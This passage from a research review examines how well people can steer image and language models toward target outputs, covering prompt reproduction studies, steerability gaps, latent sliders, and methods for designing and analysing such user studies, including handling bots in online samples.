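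max_X r − r(h) = (max_X r − max_S r) + (max_S r − r(h)).

The first bracket is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose a teacher wants a diagram of the heart, and a perfect one would be worth 10 points to her. If the best diagram the model can draw is worth 8 and she ends up with one worth 5, the producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 3.

Researchers can rarely calculate these gaps, because they don't know exactly what the teacher wants and can't search everything the model could draw. Vafa and colleagues solve this the same way Ross and colleagues did for sliders. They take an output x_g from the model and ask people to make the same model reproduce it. The value of an output is then minus its distance from the target, r(x) = −d(x_g, x). The highest possible value is 0, and the model can achieve it because x_g is in S. The producibility gap is therefore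 zero, and the steerability gap is d(x_g, h).

As with sliders, choosing targets this way favours models whose outputs vary little, so Vafa and colleagues recommend measuring producibility as well.

### Reproducing pictures with ten models

Vafa and colleagues tested ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They made each target image by giving the model a random caption from a large collection. Participants saw the target image but not its caption. They had five attempts to reproduce the image, and saw the result of each prompt before writing the next. The study covered 554 target images and 277 participants, and other people rated the 2,770 resulting images.

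Raters said they would be unsatisfied with 60% of the reproductions if they had been trying to get the target. They would be very unsatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with 10%.

Further attempts helped only modestly on average. In 62% of cases, the fifth image was closer to the target than the first, compared with the 50% expected if further attempts made no difference. The figure ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash. The standard errors were four or five percentage points, so the results for at least two of the models are consistent with no improvement.

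Participants' best images scored 23% higher on average than their first, measured with DreamSim, the similarity metric described earlier. Some of this gain is luck, because even if a participant's five attempts were equally good on average, the first would be the best only one time in five.

To estimate how much improvement was possible without any feedback, Vafa and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to write more detailed variations of 100 participants' first prompts. They did not show it the target or any of the generated images. With four variations, the same number of extra attempts people had, the best image achieved 52% of the human improvement. With 20 variations, the best image achieved 87%.

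People therefore did better than blind rewriting, but the remaining 48% doesn't have to come from understanding the model. A participant could look at the target again, notice a red scarf and add it to her prompt without learning anything about how the model works. The 52% also combines the effects of new words and a new seed, since each rewritten prompt came with both. Submitting the first prompt four more times unchanged would show how much a new seed contributes by itself.

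### The effect of the random seed

In a variant of the study, Vafa and colleagues let participants choose seeds, so that someone who liked the layout of one image could keep its seed for the next prompt. This barely changed the average similarity to the target, which was 0.674 with a choice of seeds and 0.672 without.

Randomness may still matter, because the participants didn't know the target's seed and Stable Diffusion has more than four billion possible seeds. Reusing one seed makes successive attempts easier to compare, but it doesn't reproduce the noise used to generate the target.

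In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues restricted one version of Stable Diffusion to a single seed, so the target and every attempt started from the same noise. People came closer to their targets than with the unrestricted model, but the restricted model was worse at approximating pictures made by other companies' models. Versions restricted to two or three seeds showed the same trade-off. Restricting the seeds therefore improved steerability but harmed producibility, as the framework predicts.

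The result also means that no participant could close the whole steerability gap by writing a better prompt. Researchers could estimate the part that would remain by running the target's original caption with new seeds and having people rate the results. If raters were unsatisfied with half of those images, for example, a 60% failure rate would look much less like the participants' fault.

### Rewriting headlines

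Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller study with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model rewrote a news headline in a particular style, and participants had five attempts to write instructions that would make it produce the same rewrite. They could see both headlines but couldn't use words that appeared only in the rewritten one.

One original headline was "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night", and the target was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". One participant's first instructions produced a headline with the phrases "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". By the fifth attempt, the instructions were much longer and the headline contained neither phrase.

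This was common. Raters judged the last headline closer to the target than the first 47% of the time, with a standard error of three points, so the headlines showed no sign of improvement. They were very satisfied with fewer than one headline in five.

The slider task has no equivalent to the ban on words. Without the ban, participants could tell the model to repeat the target and nearly everyone would succeed, so the task would not be informative. But the ban also causes much of the difficulty. The scores therefore measure how well people can steer a language model by describing a style, whereas people normally use these models without such a restriction.

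### Choosing pictures instead of writing prompts

Vafa and colleagues also tested a way of steering that needs only one prompt. The participant describes the target, and the program shows the resulting picture with two variations. She chooses whichever of the three she thinks will help most, and repeats this for four rounds. The program makes each variation by mixing the noise z behind the current picture with fresh noise ε:

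z′ = [(1 − λ)z + λε] / √[(1 − λ)² + λ²].

A small λ makes a small change, and λ = 1 starts again from entirely new noise. The denominator keeps the strength of the noise the same. In one version, the program used 60,000 simulated sessions to learn how large λ should be in each round. The simulated user always picked the image that DreamSim rated closest to the target.

Five hundred people took part, all using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the average gain in DreamSim similarity from the first image to the last, and how often the last image was closer.

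| Method | Everyday pictures: gain | Closer | Tile patterns: gain | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing pictures | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing pictures, learned step sizes | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

Vafa and colleagues describe this as a more than twofold improvement. In these figures, the ratio is above two only with the learned step sizes, and the standard errors are large enough that the true ratio could be well below two.

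People achieved the gain by hill climbing. They only had to recognise which picture was more promising, and the program determined what to change. The simulated user did the same with no knowledge of the model. The most steerable of the three methods therefore also requires the least understanding, so a high steerability score isn't evidence that people understand the model.

### Adapting prompts to a better model

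*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,893 participants each made at least ten attempts to reproduce one of 15 images from stock-photo and similar websites. The image models hadn't produced these targets, so the scores combine producibility with steerability.

People who used DALL-E 3 came closer to the target image than people who used DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. This was about a fifth of a standard deviation. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues reran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. The change of model alone raised similarity by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. They attribute the rest to people writing different prompts for DALL-E 3.

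The split is imprecise. The prompting effect has a p-value of 0.024, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so prompting could account for very little of the gain or for most of it.

DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts 24% longer on average than DALL-E 2 users did, but those prompts gave no significant advantage when Jahani and colleagues ran them on DALL-E 2. People seem to have discovered by trial and error that the newer model could make use of more detail. This is knowledge about the model's behaviour, but much less than knowing what each of its factors does.

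In a third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. This removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, often because GPT-4 added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. Automatic rewriting did help in Vafa and colleagues' blind test, probably because that test counted only the best of several rewritten prompts, while Jahani and colleagues averaged over all of them.

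They also generated ten images from each prompt and averaged the similarity scores, so a single lucky seed had less effect on the prompt's score.

### A newer measurement

The models in both studies are now old. *AtelierEval* (2026) reports a test with newer models, in which 24 novices and 24 skilled users each wrote prompts for 30 tasks. In ten of these tasks, they had to imitate a target image. They wrote one prompt per target and never saw the result, so they couldn't improve the prompt by trial and error.

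Four image models each generated four pictures from every prompt, and only the best of the four counted. An AI judge checked the prompt and the picture separately against a list of the target's visible properties, such as its objects, their arrangement and the style. Eight AI models that can read images did the same tasks. The table shows the percentage of properties present for two of the image models. The image-reading models in the table were told to reason in a structured way.

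| Who wrote the prompt | In the prompt | In GPT-Image-1's picture | In Flux Pro's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40.4 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| Skilled users | 71.3 | 70.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.6 | 76.5 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 77.5 | 57.3 |

Checking prompts separately from pictures helps locate the failures. Novices mentioned only two-fifths of the target's properties, and their pictures contained about the same share, so most of their difficulty was in describing the target. Skilled users described it much better. Their GPT-Image-1 pictures contained about the same share of the properties as their prompts, but with Flux Pro the share was 18 percentage points lower in the pictures than in the prompts. A picture can also contain a property the prompt didn't mention, so more of the requested properties may be lost than these averages suggest.

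These percentages aren't comparable with Vafa and colleagues' satisfaction ratings, because a picture can contain every property on a list and still look quite different from the target. All four image models had the same targets, so the test doesn't remove the producibility gap. Participants also didn't know which model would draw their picture, so they couldn't use knowledge of a particular model, and the test measured their skill at describing images.

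### When the output doesn't follow the prompt

Vafa and colleagues have more direct evidence that the models are partly at fault. They showed raters a participant's prompt and asked whether it better described the target or the picture the model made from it. If the prompt were accurate and the model drew everything in it, the two pictures would fit equally well and raters would choose the target about half the time. They chose it 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% for fifth prompts. By the fifth prompt, participants were often describing the target well enough, but the model was drawing something else.

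With language models, researchers can study this without human participants. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite texts, then measured the results' reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They treated each text as a point, with each property as a coordinate from 0 to 1, so they could distinguish between a rewrite that moved the text the wrong distance and one that moved it in the wrong direction.

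Suppose a text scores 0.2 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants to raise only the difficulty, to 0.6. The model's version scores 0.5 for both. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25. The unwanted rise in formality was also 0.3, and dividing that by the total distance moved, 0.42, gives a side effect of about 0.71. This is close to the median of 0.718 that Chang, Schnabel and colleagues found for Llama 3.3 70B, a fairly large open model.

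That model tended to make texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. In the terms used for sliders, the instruction "make this harder to read" is an entangled control. Adding instructions such as "don't change anything else" did not solve the problem. Generating many versions and keeping the best reduced the error, which shows that the models could often produce a better text than their first.

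This is the closest that prompt studies come to measuring interpretability, but the entanglement is between an instruction and the properties of the output. A model might have separate internal factors for difficulty and formality, and still change both in response to that instruction. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The researchers trained image models on deliberately flawed data, such as images with incomplete captions, and found that changing a model's internal activity could often produce concepts that prompts no longer could. People's failures with prompts are therefore poor evidence about whether the underlying factors are understandable.

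### Which outputs can any prompt reach?

Even if a model can produce an output, there may be no permitted prompt that leads to it, and if there is one, a person may not find it. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such a prompt exists. It calls an outcome reachable from a given starting conversation if some sequence of permitted inputs leads to it. A model is controllable over a set of outcomes if it can reach all of them from every starting point.

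Nobody can try every prompt, so their method draws inputs at random and records what happens. Let N be the number of possible outcomes, p the smallest probability worth detecting and δ the accepted risk of missing something. The required number of samples is

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

For example, someone might want to know which numbers of cars, from zero to nine, a model can be made to draw. With N = 10, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 104 samples, which is enough for at least a 95% chance of seeing every number of cars that turns up at least 5% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on how the model works.

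Cheng and colleagues found that current language and image models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results depended heavily on the model and the task. But the method's guarantee applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from. An outcome that never appears in 104 random prompts may be easy to get with an unusual prompt that a skilled person would think of. Testing which outcomes people can reach would require human participants.

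### Sliders for diffusion models

SliderSpace, the method mentioned earlier for finding sliders in diffusion models, brings these models closer to the original task. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) explain in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* that the method generates many images and converts each into a list of numbers with CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space. It then finds the main directions in which these lists vary. For each direction, it trains a small add-on to the image model that changes images in that direction, and a slider controls the add-on's strength.

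People may not be able to recognise the directions, even though they are perpendicular in CLIP's space. Cherep and colleagues trained 64 sliders for each of four subjects, such as faces, and selected ten by hand that had recognisable effects and were useful for their questions. According to an article by Adobe Research (2025), where some of SliderSpace's developers work, the team began with sliders for the parts a person would think of when drawing a dog, such as its ears and tail, but the model's own images varied more in whether the dog resembled a golden retriever or a pit bull.

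Cherep and colleagues used their sliders to study AI models, not people. They first considered letting the models set the sliders, but this was impractical because the models moved back and forth in tiny steps by trial and error. Instead, the researchers asked the models to choose between two pictures.

Similar sliders now exist for text. In *DimSteer* (2026), 16 people used both automatically discovered style sliders and ordinary prompts with the same small language model. They answered questions about effort, sense of control and whether the sliders revealed options they hadn't thought of.

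Nobody appears to have asked people to match a target using sliders of this kind, although the original task would need little change. With the prompt and seed fixed, a diffusion model with ten sliders again turns ten numbers into a picture, so researchers could generate the target from a random setting. They could also compare ten hand-picked sliders with ten rejected ones of similar strength. If people did no better with the hand-picked set, the researchers' sense of which sliders are recognisable would be a poor guide to which ones other people can use.

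## How should a study be run and analysed?

Researchers who repeat the original comparison, or extend it to sliders for newer models, must decide whose results to count, how many people to recruit and how many trained networks to compare. These decisions can change the size of a difference between models and whether anyone detects it.

### People who solve nothing

In the online study of handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues dropped everyone who solved none of the seven questions. They did this partly because several people never noticed the digit buttons, which had not appeared in the practice questions, and partly to exclude people who gave up completely on the hardest models. They kept 42% of recruits for the ten-factor autoencoder and 88% for the ten-factor semi-supervised model.

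A rule like this raises the scores of hard models most. Suppose a participant solves each question with probability p, independently of the others. Among people who solve at least one of seven questions, the average completion rate is

p / (1 − (1 − p)⁷).

If p is 0.15, the rule removes 32% of participants, and the average among the rest is 0.22. If p is 0.70, it removes almost nobody and the average stays at 0.70. The gap between the two models shrinks from 0.55 to 0.48.

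The rule removed more people from the autoencoder group than this calculation predicts, probably because some people gave up on the whole session. The excluded people solved nothing, so we can count them as zeros in the average. The autoencoder's completion rate then falls from 0.35 to about 0.15 and the semi-supervised model's from 0.71 to about 0.62, so the gap grows from 0.36 to 0.48. The exclusions may also hide an effect of adding sliders. The five-factor and ten-factor autoencoders have nearly equal averages, but both averages leave out everyone who solved nothing.

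People who give up on a hard model belong in the analysis, because giving up is a result. If people miss a button, the problem is with the instructions, and a practice question that requires the button would fix it. Researchers can safely exclude people who fail the practice questions if they do so before assigning anyone to a model, because the model then can't affect who stays.

If more people quit partway through on one model than on another, analysing only complete sessions favours the model with more dropouts. One solution is to count the dropouts' remaining questions as unsolved, then check whether the conclusion changes if those questions are left out.

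### The same people or different people

A within-person comparison, like the one on the artificial datasets, cancels out differences in skill and patience between people if those who do well on one model also tend to do well on another.

That tendency was weak here, as the published test statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between a person's completion rates on the autoencoder and on the ground-truth model. The main benefit of the within-person design was that testing three models took 15 people rather than 45.

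When each participant uses several models, experience with one can affect performance on the next. Someone who starts with the autoencoder may settle into trial and error and continue with it on a model they could have understood. Randomizing the order spreads this effect across the models but doesn't remove it. With three models, a study needs a multiple of six participants to use each of the six possible orders equally often. With enough people, researchers can check for carry-over by comparing results from only the first model each person used.

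Participants should rate the difficulty of each model immediately after using it. Ross and colleagues also asked for difficulty ratings at the end of the session, but set them aside because participants said it was easy to forget the first model by then. On dSprites, the autoencoder and the VAE received identical average ratings at the end, although participants had rated the autoencoder harder when asked immediately after using it.

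A between-person comparison avoids carry-over but needs more people. It makes most sense when a session with one model is already long, or when learning one model is likely to change how people approach another.

### Slow solvers

A time limit affects average time and error AUC as well as the completion rate. Suppose everyone solves model A's questions in 60 seconds, while on model B half the participants solve them in 60 seconds and the others skip after 35. Model B's average time is then 47.5 seconds, so the harder model looks faster. Error AUC has the same problem, because error stops accumulating when a participant gives up.

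Researchers can set a single time limit, such as 120 seconds, and count a skipped question as unsolved until that limit. For error AUC, they can hold the last error constant until the limit. They should then plot the share of questions solved over time. If one model leads at 30 seconds and another at 120, readers can see that the ranking depends on the limit.

Dang and colleagues set no time limit, so that people could concentrate on solving each question as well as possible. This suits a study of how people work, but it means that whether people finish a question depends heavily on their patience. Flat payment adds to the problem, because people earn more per hour by skipping questions.

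### What 15 people per group can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. For two groups of n people, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

(t₁ + t₂) × √(2/n)

standard deviations. Here t₁ is the value that a test statistic must exceed to count as significant, and t₂ is the extra margin needed to exceed it 80% of the time. With 15 people per group and the usual 5% level, this is (2.05 + 0.86) × 0.365, or 1.06 standard deviations. Completion rates on the digits had a standard deviation of about 0.25 within each group, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more.

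Dividing the 5% level by 435 tests raises t₁ from 2.05 to about 4.5. The smallest detectable difference is then about 2 standard deviations, or half the scale from 0 to 1. If the true completion rates of the five-factor autoencoder and the semi-supervised model were the observed 0.38 and 0.73, a study of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of passing the corrected threshold. Detecting a difference of 1.06 standard deviations at that threshold would have required about 43 people per group.

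Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. With 15 people per group, an observed difference must exceed 0.75 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference is 0.5, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least 50%.

The best remedy for multiple testing is to run fewer tests. A researcher can choose one main measure, such as completion rate, and write down a few comparisons before collecting data. With three planned comparisons and 15 people per group, the smallest detectable difference is about 1.25 standard deviations. The researcher can still report the other measures descriptively, with confidence intervals.

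Comparing good models with each other still requires more people. The beta-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model differed by 0.11 in completion rate, and detecting a difference that small takes about 80 people per group.

Asking each person more questions also helps. If everyone had the same 0.75 chance of solving each dSprites question with the ground-truth model, their averages over five questions would still have a standard deviation of 0.19. The observed standard deviation was 0.26, so more than half of the variance could come from the small number of questions. Ten questions would halve that part of the variance, but would make the session longer and more tiring.

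### One network is not a method

The calculations so far concern differences between people. Researchers who want to know whether a training method tends to produce interpretable models also have to consider differences between networks trained with that method.

Locatello and colleagues trained each method with several settings and 50 random starting points (seeds). Method and regularisation strength together explained only 59% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the rest came from the seed. In many cases, a model with poor settings and a favourable seed scored higher than one with good settings and an unfavourable seed.

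These are disentanglement scores. Nobody has measured how much people's reconstruction scores vary between seeds, so we can assume some values for illustration. Say the true completion rates of networks trained with the same method but different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.10, and individual people's scores vary around each network's rate with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table shows the standard error of the difference between two methods, which is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true difference.

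| Trained copies per method | People per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 150 | 0.05 |

Thirty people spread over ten copies give a better estimate than 1,500 people who all use one copy. With only one copy per method, a researcher can conclude that one particular network was easier to use than another, but can't draw conclusions about the methods that produced them. Comparing the two networks may be enough for someone choosing between finished models.

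Researchers also have to avoid choosing the copies that favour their hypothesis. If they could identify the most usable of ten copies and tested only that one, they would raise the method's expected score by about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.15 in this example. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) similarly argues that one good disentanglement score from a particular seed shows that a good model exists but doesn't help practitioners find it.

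Choosing settings on a dataset with known factors is unreliable. Locatello and colleagues picked the settings that scored best for one seed, then trained a network with those settings from another seed and compared it with a randomly chosen network. The network with the selected settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure, but 59.3% of the time on a different dataset.

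### Separating people, targets and networks

Targets also vary in difficulty, since a target close to the starting output is easier to reconstruct. Dang and colleagues balanced some of this variation by giving each participant the same seven starting faces with both types of slider. They changed the order and the target positions so that nobody could reuse an earlier answer.

A mixed-effects model can account for all these sources of variation at once. If p is the probability that a participant solves a question, one version is

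log[p / (1 − p)] = method + position in session + person + target + trained copy.

The analysis estimates a separate value for each method and for each position in the session. It treats the people, targets and trained copies as samples from larger groups, and estimates how much each group varies. The uncertainty about a method then includes the possibility that another trained copy would have behaved differently. When everyone uses several methods, the analysis should also let the difference between methods vary from person to person.

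If a study has only one copy per method, this analysis can't separate the effect of the method from the peculiarities of the copy. Dang and colleagues used only one network, so their statistical models included a term for differences between participants but none for differences between networks. That was reasonable for a study of slider designs, but their estimates may not hold for other networks.

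A simpler alternative is to average all the scores for each copy and run a t-test on those averages. With ten copies per method, 15 people per copy and the variation assumed in the table, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16.

### Chatbots, bots and careless people

Ross and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed. Anyone who repeats the study online now has to consider whether the participants are people and whether they do the task themselves.

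The best evidence on chatbot use comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people to their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services, whose histories the researchers did not collect. It could also be lower across all Prolific participants, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

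The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking a worker's record across many studies. They also found that half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a limited set, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not cover.

Estimates of how many participants are fully automated differ. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that Ross and colleagues used, and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of AI agents. By contrast, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants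 on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, since careless people can fail them too. The study behind the low estimate also has a conflict of interest. Prolific funded it, employs two of its authors and has not let outside researchers examine its detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In a pilot, the detector classified all 125 AI sessions and all 124 human sessions correctly, but the AI sessions came from only five systems.

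Both estimates concern surveys, but slider tasks are closer to behavioural experiments, in which people respond to what they see on a screen. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch et al. (2026) raised the possibility that bots had entered such experiments, based on unusual response times in one of their own datasets. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data, compared them with data collected offline and concluded that the response times were not evidence of bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted this, but in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* they showed videos of three typical experiments being performed by bots they had made entirely by prompting an AI.

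A bot could probably complete a slider task. Ross and colleagues ran their networks in the participant's browser, so a script might be able to read the target's settings directly. If 10% of participants were bots that completed every trial, completion rates of 0.15 and 0.75 would become about 0.24 and 0.78, and the gap would shrink by a tenth. Bots that completed no trials would shrink it by the same amount. A bot that hill climbs could be more misleading, because it might do better on the disentangled model and so produce the expected ranking without any human understanding.

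Traditional attention checks are no longer enough. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, concludes that AI agents can pass nearly all of them. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* lists newer options, including visual illusions that affect people and AI systems differently, questions that an AI can answer but most people can't, and recordings of mouse movements. A guide from WULab, a university laboratory, *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, recommends designing tasks that are difficult or unattractive to do with AI.

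For a slider study, researchers can keep the target's settings on their own server and send only the finished picture to the browser. They should not exclude people just because their movements look mechanical, since a careful person may also sweep each slider from end to end. Researchers can also test a smaller group in person for comparison. If that group's results rank the models in the same order, bots are unlikely to explain the online result.

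Careless participants are probably a bigger problem than bots. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human responses between types of platform were several times larger than the effects of AI agents or chatbot help. Platforms that recruit their own participants had the best responses.

### Setting the range of a slider

Ross and colleagues set most sliders to run from the smallest to the largest value in the data, so a few extreme values can squeeze the useful settings into a small part of the slider.

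In Sinelines, half the values of wave amplitude and half the values of wave frequency are below 0.69, but the largest value of each in a sample of 10,000 curves would be about 9.8 on average. If a slider ran from 0 to that largest value, half of all targets would lie in its lowest 7%, or 21 pixels on a slider 300 pixels wide, so a participant who understood the frequency control perfectly could still struggle to set it.

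Limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles would put the middle value 15% of the way along the slider. The program would then have to draw targets from within those limits, or some would be unreachable. Another option is to space the settings by percentile, so that each tenth of the slider covers a tenth of the data. This gives common values more room, but equal movements no longer change the amplitude by equal amounts, which may make the control harder to understand.

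Dang and colleagues' face sliders had no natural limits, so they ran a pilot and chose a range of −5 to 5, because larger values changed the image more but could also distort it. Researchers should apply the same rule for setting ranges to every model and check that the smallest slider movement is fine enough to reach the threshold. Buttons or arrow keys for small steps would also help people who know which value they want but can't place the slider precisely.

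### A protocol

The following plan is for comparing two training methods on unlabelled images.

1. Write down the claim, the main measure, the planned comparisons, the exclusion rules and the number of participants before collecting data.
2. Train at least ten copies of a network with each method, using settings fixed in advance. Test every copy, or choose at random which ones to test.
3. Add a model that should be easy and one that should be hard, on artificial data if necessary, to check that the task works.
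4. Give every model the same number and type of controls, and set all slider ranges by the same rule.
5. Measure how much each model's outputs vary at random settings, and run several simulated hill climbers on the same questions that people will answer.
6. Use a pilot to choose the distance, threshold and time limit. Check that some people succeed and some fail on each model.
7. Give everyone practice with every type of control. Apply the checks for attention and automation at this stage, and only then assign people to networks.
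8. Let each person use one copy from each method, in a balanced order. Start from the same source images for both methods, and ask for a difficulty rating straight after each network.
9. After the reconstruction questions for each network, show new targets and ask for a full setting of the controls with no feedback.
10. Analyse everyone who was assigned, with terms for people, targets and trained copies. Report the size of each difference and its confidence interval.
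11. Publish the networks, the questions and the record of slider movements, so that others can test explanations that the original researchers didn't consider.

A study with ten copies per method and 15 people for each pair of copies needs 150 participants. The table lists the main ways its results could still be misleading.

| Confound | How it distorts the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | A model whose outputs all look alike is easy to match | Report the variation between random outputs and the reconstruction error |
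| Slider range and precision | Extreme values leave little room for common settings | Use the same percentile limits for every model and test the smallest step |
| Number and type of controls | Extra sliders add work, and a button can skip a difficult search | Match the controls, or use questions in which the extra control doesn't help |
| Distance | The score may stay flat or fall when a participant makes a correct move | Plot the distance along each slider, and have people rate the final matches |
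| Targets | One model's targets may start closer or be easier to recognise | Use the same source images and report the starting distances |
| Hill climbing | People can match a target without understanding the controls | Compare people with simulated climbers and add questions without feedback |
| Exclusions | Dropping people who fail makes hard models look easier | Exclude people only before assignment and count everyone after it |
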